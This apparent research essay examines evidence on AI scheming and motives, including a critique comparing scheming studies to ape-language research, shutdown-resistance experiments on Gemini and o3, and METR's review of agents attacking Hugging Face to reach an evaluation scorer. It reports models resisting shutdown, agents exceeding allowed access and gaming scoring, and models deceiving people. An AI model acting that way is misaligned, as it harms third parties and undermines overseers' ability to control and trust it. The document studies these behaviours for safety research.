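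It's hard to say which effect is larger. The easiest and hardest models had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference between 51% and 22% came from how the researchers trained the models. A success rate for planted goals therefore may not apply to goals that nobody planted.

### Scheming models and signing apes

Outside these tests, researchers dispute what the right answer is. They disagree especially about whether models scheme, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers or users don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They say they want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

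The ape language studies began with exciting anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words into new meanings. Herbert Terrace then recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. He also considered the possibility that apes might just make signs for things they like until someone gives them a treat. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Funding collapsed after Terrace published his results.

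Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the research on scheming:

- Much of the evidence is anecdotal. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
- Studies often lack a suitable control. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and they did. This is also what one would expect from a model that simply follows instructions.
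- It is often unclear what would count as scheming. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals inside a sinister story. If a model wavered between recommending two desserts, nobody would be alarmed.
- Researchers use mental terms that their results don't support. A model that can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations doesn't necessarily know that it is being tested itself.

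They also respond to the objection that anecdotes are enough when the worst case is so bad. They compare an anecdote to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out, since a single call can't show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. Another objection is that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. They reply that how bad something would be shouldn't affect how likely we think it is, which seems right. A developer can take precautions against a 5% risk without calling it 50%.

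"Lessons from a Chimp" argues that models' reasoning texts are suggestive but may only partly reflect what determines the output, in response to those who say that scheming is plain to see in them. The paper compares research on AI scheming with earlier research on ape language, and accepts that the two differ in one respect, because models are improving quickly and chimpanzees weren't.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had already responded to a version of this argument. It pointed out that models merely role-playing as evil AIs could still do real harm, according to a forum discussion, *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down and lied about it*. That is a good reason to worry about the behaviour, but it doesn't make it correct to attribute harmful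 goals to the model. Whether a model is role-playing also matters for predicting what it will do in a different scenario.

The dessert example could be turned into an experiment. If a model wavered as much over desserts as over its own shutdown, the shutdown result would be evidence about how it handles conflicting instructions in general. If it resisted only the shutdown, that resistance would need a further explanation.

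### Whether models wanted to keep running

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, has come close to running that experiment. It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the interference but didn't end it.

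In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply with shutdown. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so trying to save its work counted as a failure. With no advance warning, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, compliance rose to 84%. It reached 100% when they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else and told the model to keep asking for problems.

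Gemini still complied every time when told it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. The table compares these results with the predictions of three rival attributions.

| Attribution | Shutdown clearly has priority | The same, and the model will be wiped | Shutdown comes after the task |
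|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to survive for its own sake | Some resistance | More resistance | Some resistance |
| It wants to finish the task | Resistance, unless obeying matters more to it | The same | Compliance |
| It is unsure which instruction matters more | Compliance | Compliance | Compliance |
| What Gemini did | Complied in 100% of runs | Complied in 100% | Complied in 100% |

The last column is the most informative about a desire to survive, because a model that wanted to keep running would still have had a reason to resist after the task was done. o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied every time in these three conditions, over 500 runs each. The models could still have a weak desire to survive that obedience always overrides, but Google DeepMind concludes that this setting gives very little evidence for one. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure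 rate of up to about 0.3%.

The results don't distinguish as clearly between the other two attributions. One commenter thought the warning was already clear enough, arguing that if someone told you to take a maths quiz and to let them have your pen if they came for it, you wouldn't hide the pen. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's side compared the situation to an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end early might be part of the puzzle. In 89% of the runs where Gemini disobeyed despite the warning, its reasoning text included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

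Some of the apparent resistance also came from a misunderstanding about how to comply. Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept the shutdown, and the strict measure counted this as a failure.

Another commenter objected to the whole contrast, arguing that a model might see that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, yet obey because explicit instructions carried more weight. On this view, the clearer wording overrode the model's reason to resist but didn't show that the reason was absent. The reply was that this reasoning concerned one particular task, and that a model whose priorities people can set in a sentence is much less worrying than one with a lasting goal of its own. The commenter answered that a model could be just as dangerous if it worked out afresh in each conversation that staying on was useful. The commenter who had compared the test to a maths quiz suggested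 training a goal into the model, instead of putting it in the prompt, and seeing whether it resisted shutdown for the sake of that goal. This would test the disagreement better than any further change of wording.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models still interfered with shutdown, and the wording of the instruction and its position in the prompt affected how often they did so. The paper describes them as interfering *to complete the task*, so Palisade's and Google DeepMind's views are closer than the word "self-preservation" suggests. The two groups differ mainly over how well clear instructions work. Google DeepMind found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than its own.

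### Inferring motives from the records of an incident

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. One of Summerfield and colleagues' main complaints has less force here, because nobody had designed a story to tempt the agents into the attack. But the investigators had to work out the motives afterwards from what the agents had written and done.

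For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents' attack seemed primarily motivated by a wish to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked. The obvious alternative explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks impossible to complete as intended and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

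The investigators had AI analysts label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The analysts found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in task solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. They also found a wish for shared resources (66 agents), opportunistic exploration (44), an assignment from another agent (25), a wish to reset the program the agent was working on (25) and a wish to help other agents (21).

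At least 86 agents must therefore have had both of the first two motives, and the conclusion depends on which one the analysts judged to be primary. They judged the primary motive to be understanding or accessing the scorer for about 60% of agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help, only a broad hope of finding something interesting.

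The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and worries that its summaries were too charitable. Labels from copies of one model also aren't independent, because the copies can share the same biases, like observers who share a stereotype. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

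Confusion about instructions explained much of the shutdown behaviour, but it is a poor explanation for the attack. In the transcripts METR checked for such confusion, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and METR found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. However, some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and a researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases.

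One investigator's personal account first appeared in Planned Obsolescence, and a reader of it suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. This fits the agents' interest in the scorer, but it less easily explains why some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances and help only the others. They may have wanted to help, as several wrote, or they may have had nothing to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

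The natural way to distinguish these motives would be to give the same choice to an agent with a solvable task, which has something to lose. METR couldn't do this with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

### From cases to an error rate

*Why did my model do that?* reports that changing the prompt or the environment was its most effective way to test a hypothesis about a model's motive. However, it can be hard to tell what such a change did. Telling Gemini that shutdown had priority, for example, may have removed its uncertainty or given it a stronger reason to obey. The post therefore recommends combining methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Its investigations also found motives that few people would have guessed. In one case, DeepSeek R1 apparently deceived to stay consistent with earlier behaviour of its own that the researchers had made up.

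The test situation matters as much as the method. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) warns that conflicting directives and unintended nudges can produce interesting behaviour that reveals little about what a model wants. Before running the model, a researcher can reduce this risk by writing down what each rival attribution predicts and discarding any situation where the predictions are all the same.

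Even a series of excellent investigations wouldn't show how often researchers are wrong. People investigate the cases that look alarming, and seldom write up the thousands of runs in which a model did as it was told. Most of the cases they investigate also have no known correct answer to check against. Researchers may eventually agree on why Gemini resisted shutdown, but we can't count their explanation as correct in the way we can when they identify a goal that was deliberately planted in a model.

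Planted-goal tests do have an answer key, but they leave out half of the problem. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't tell us how often an investigator would "find" a hidden goal in a model without one. Suppose an investigator detects 58% of hidden goals and also reports one in 20% of the models that have none. If half of all models had a hidden goal, 74% of its reports would be about models that really had one. If only 5% did, the figure would be

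$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.58}{0.05 \times 0.58 + 0.95 \times 0.20} \approx 0.13$$

The 20% is invented, because none of these studies measured the real figure. To measure it, a study would have to mix ordinary models in with the altered ones, not tell the investigators which are which, and let them answer that there is nothing to find.
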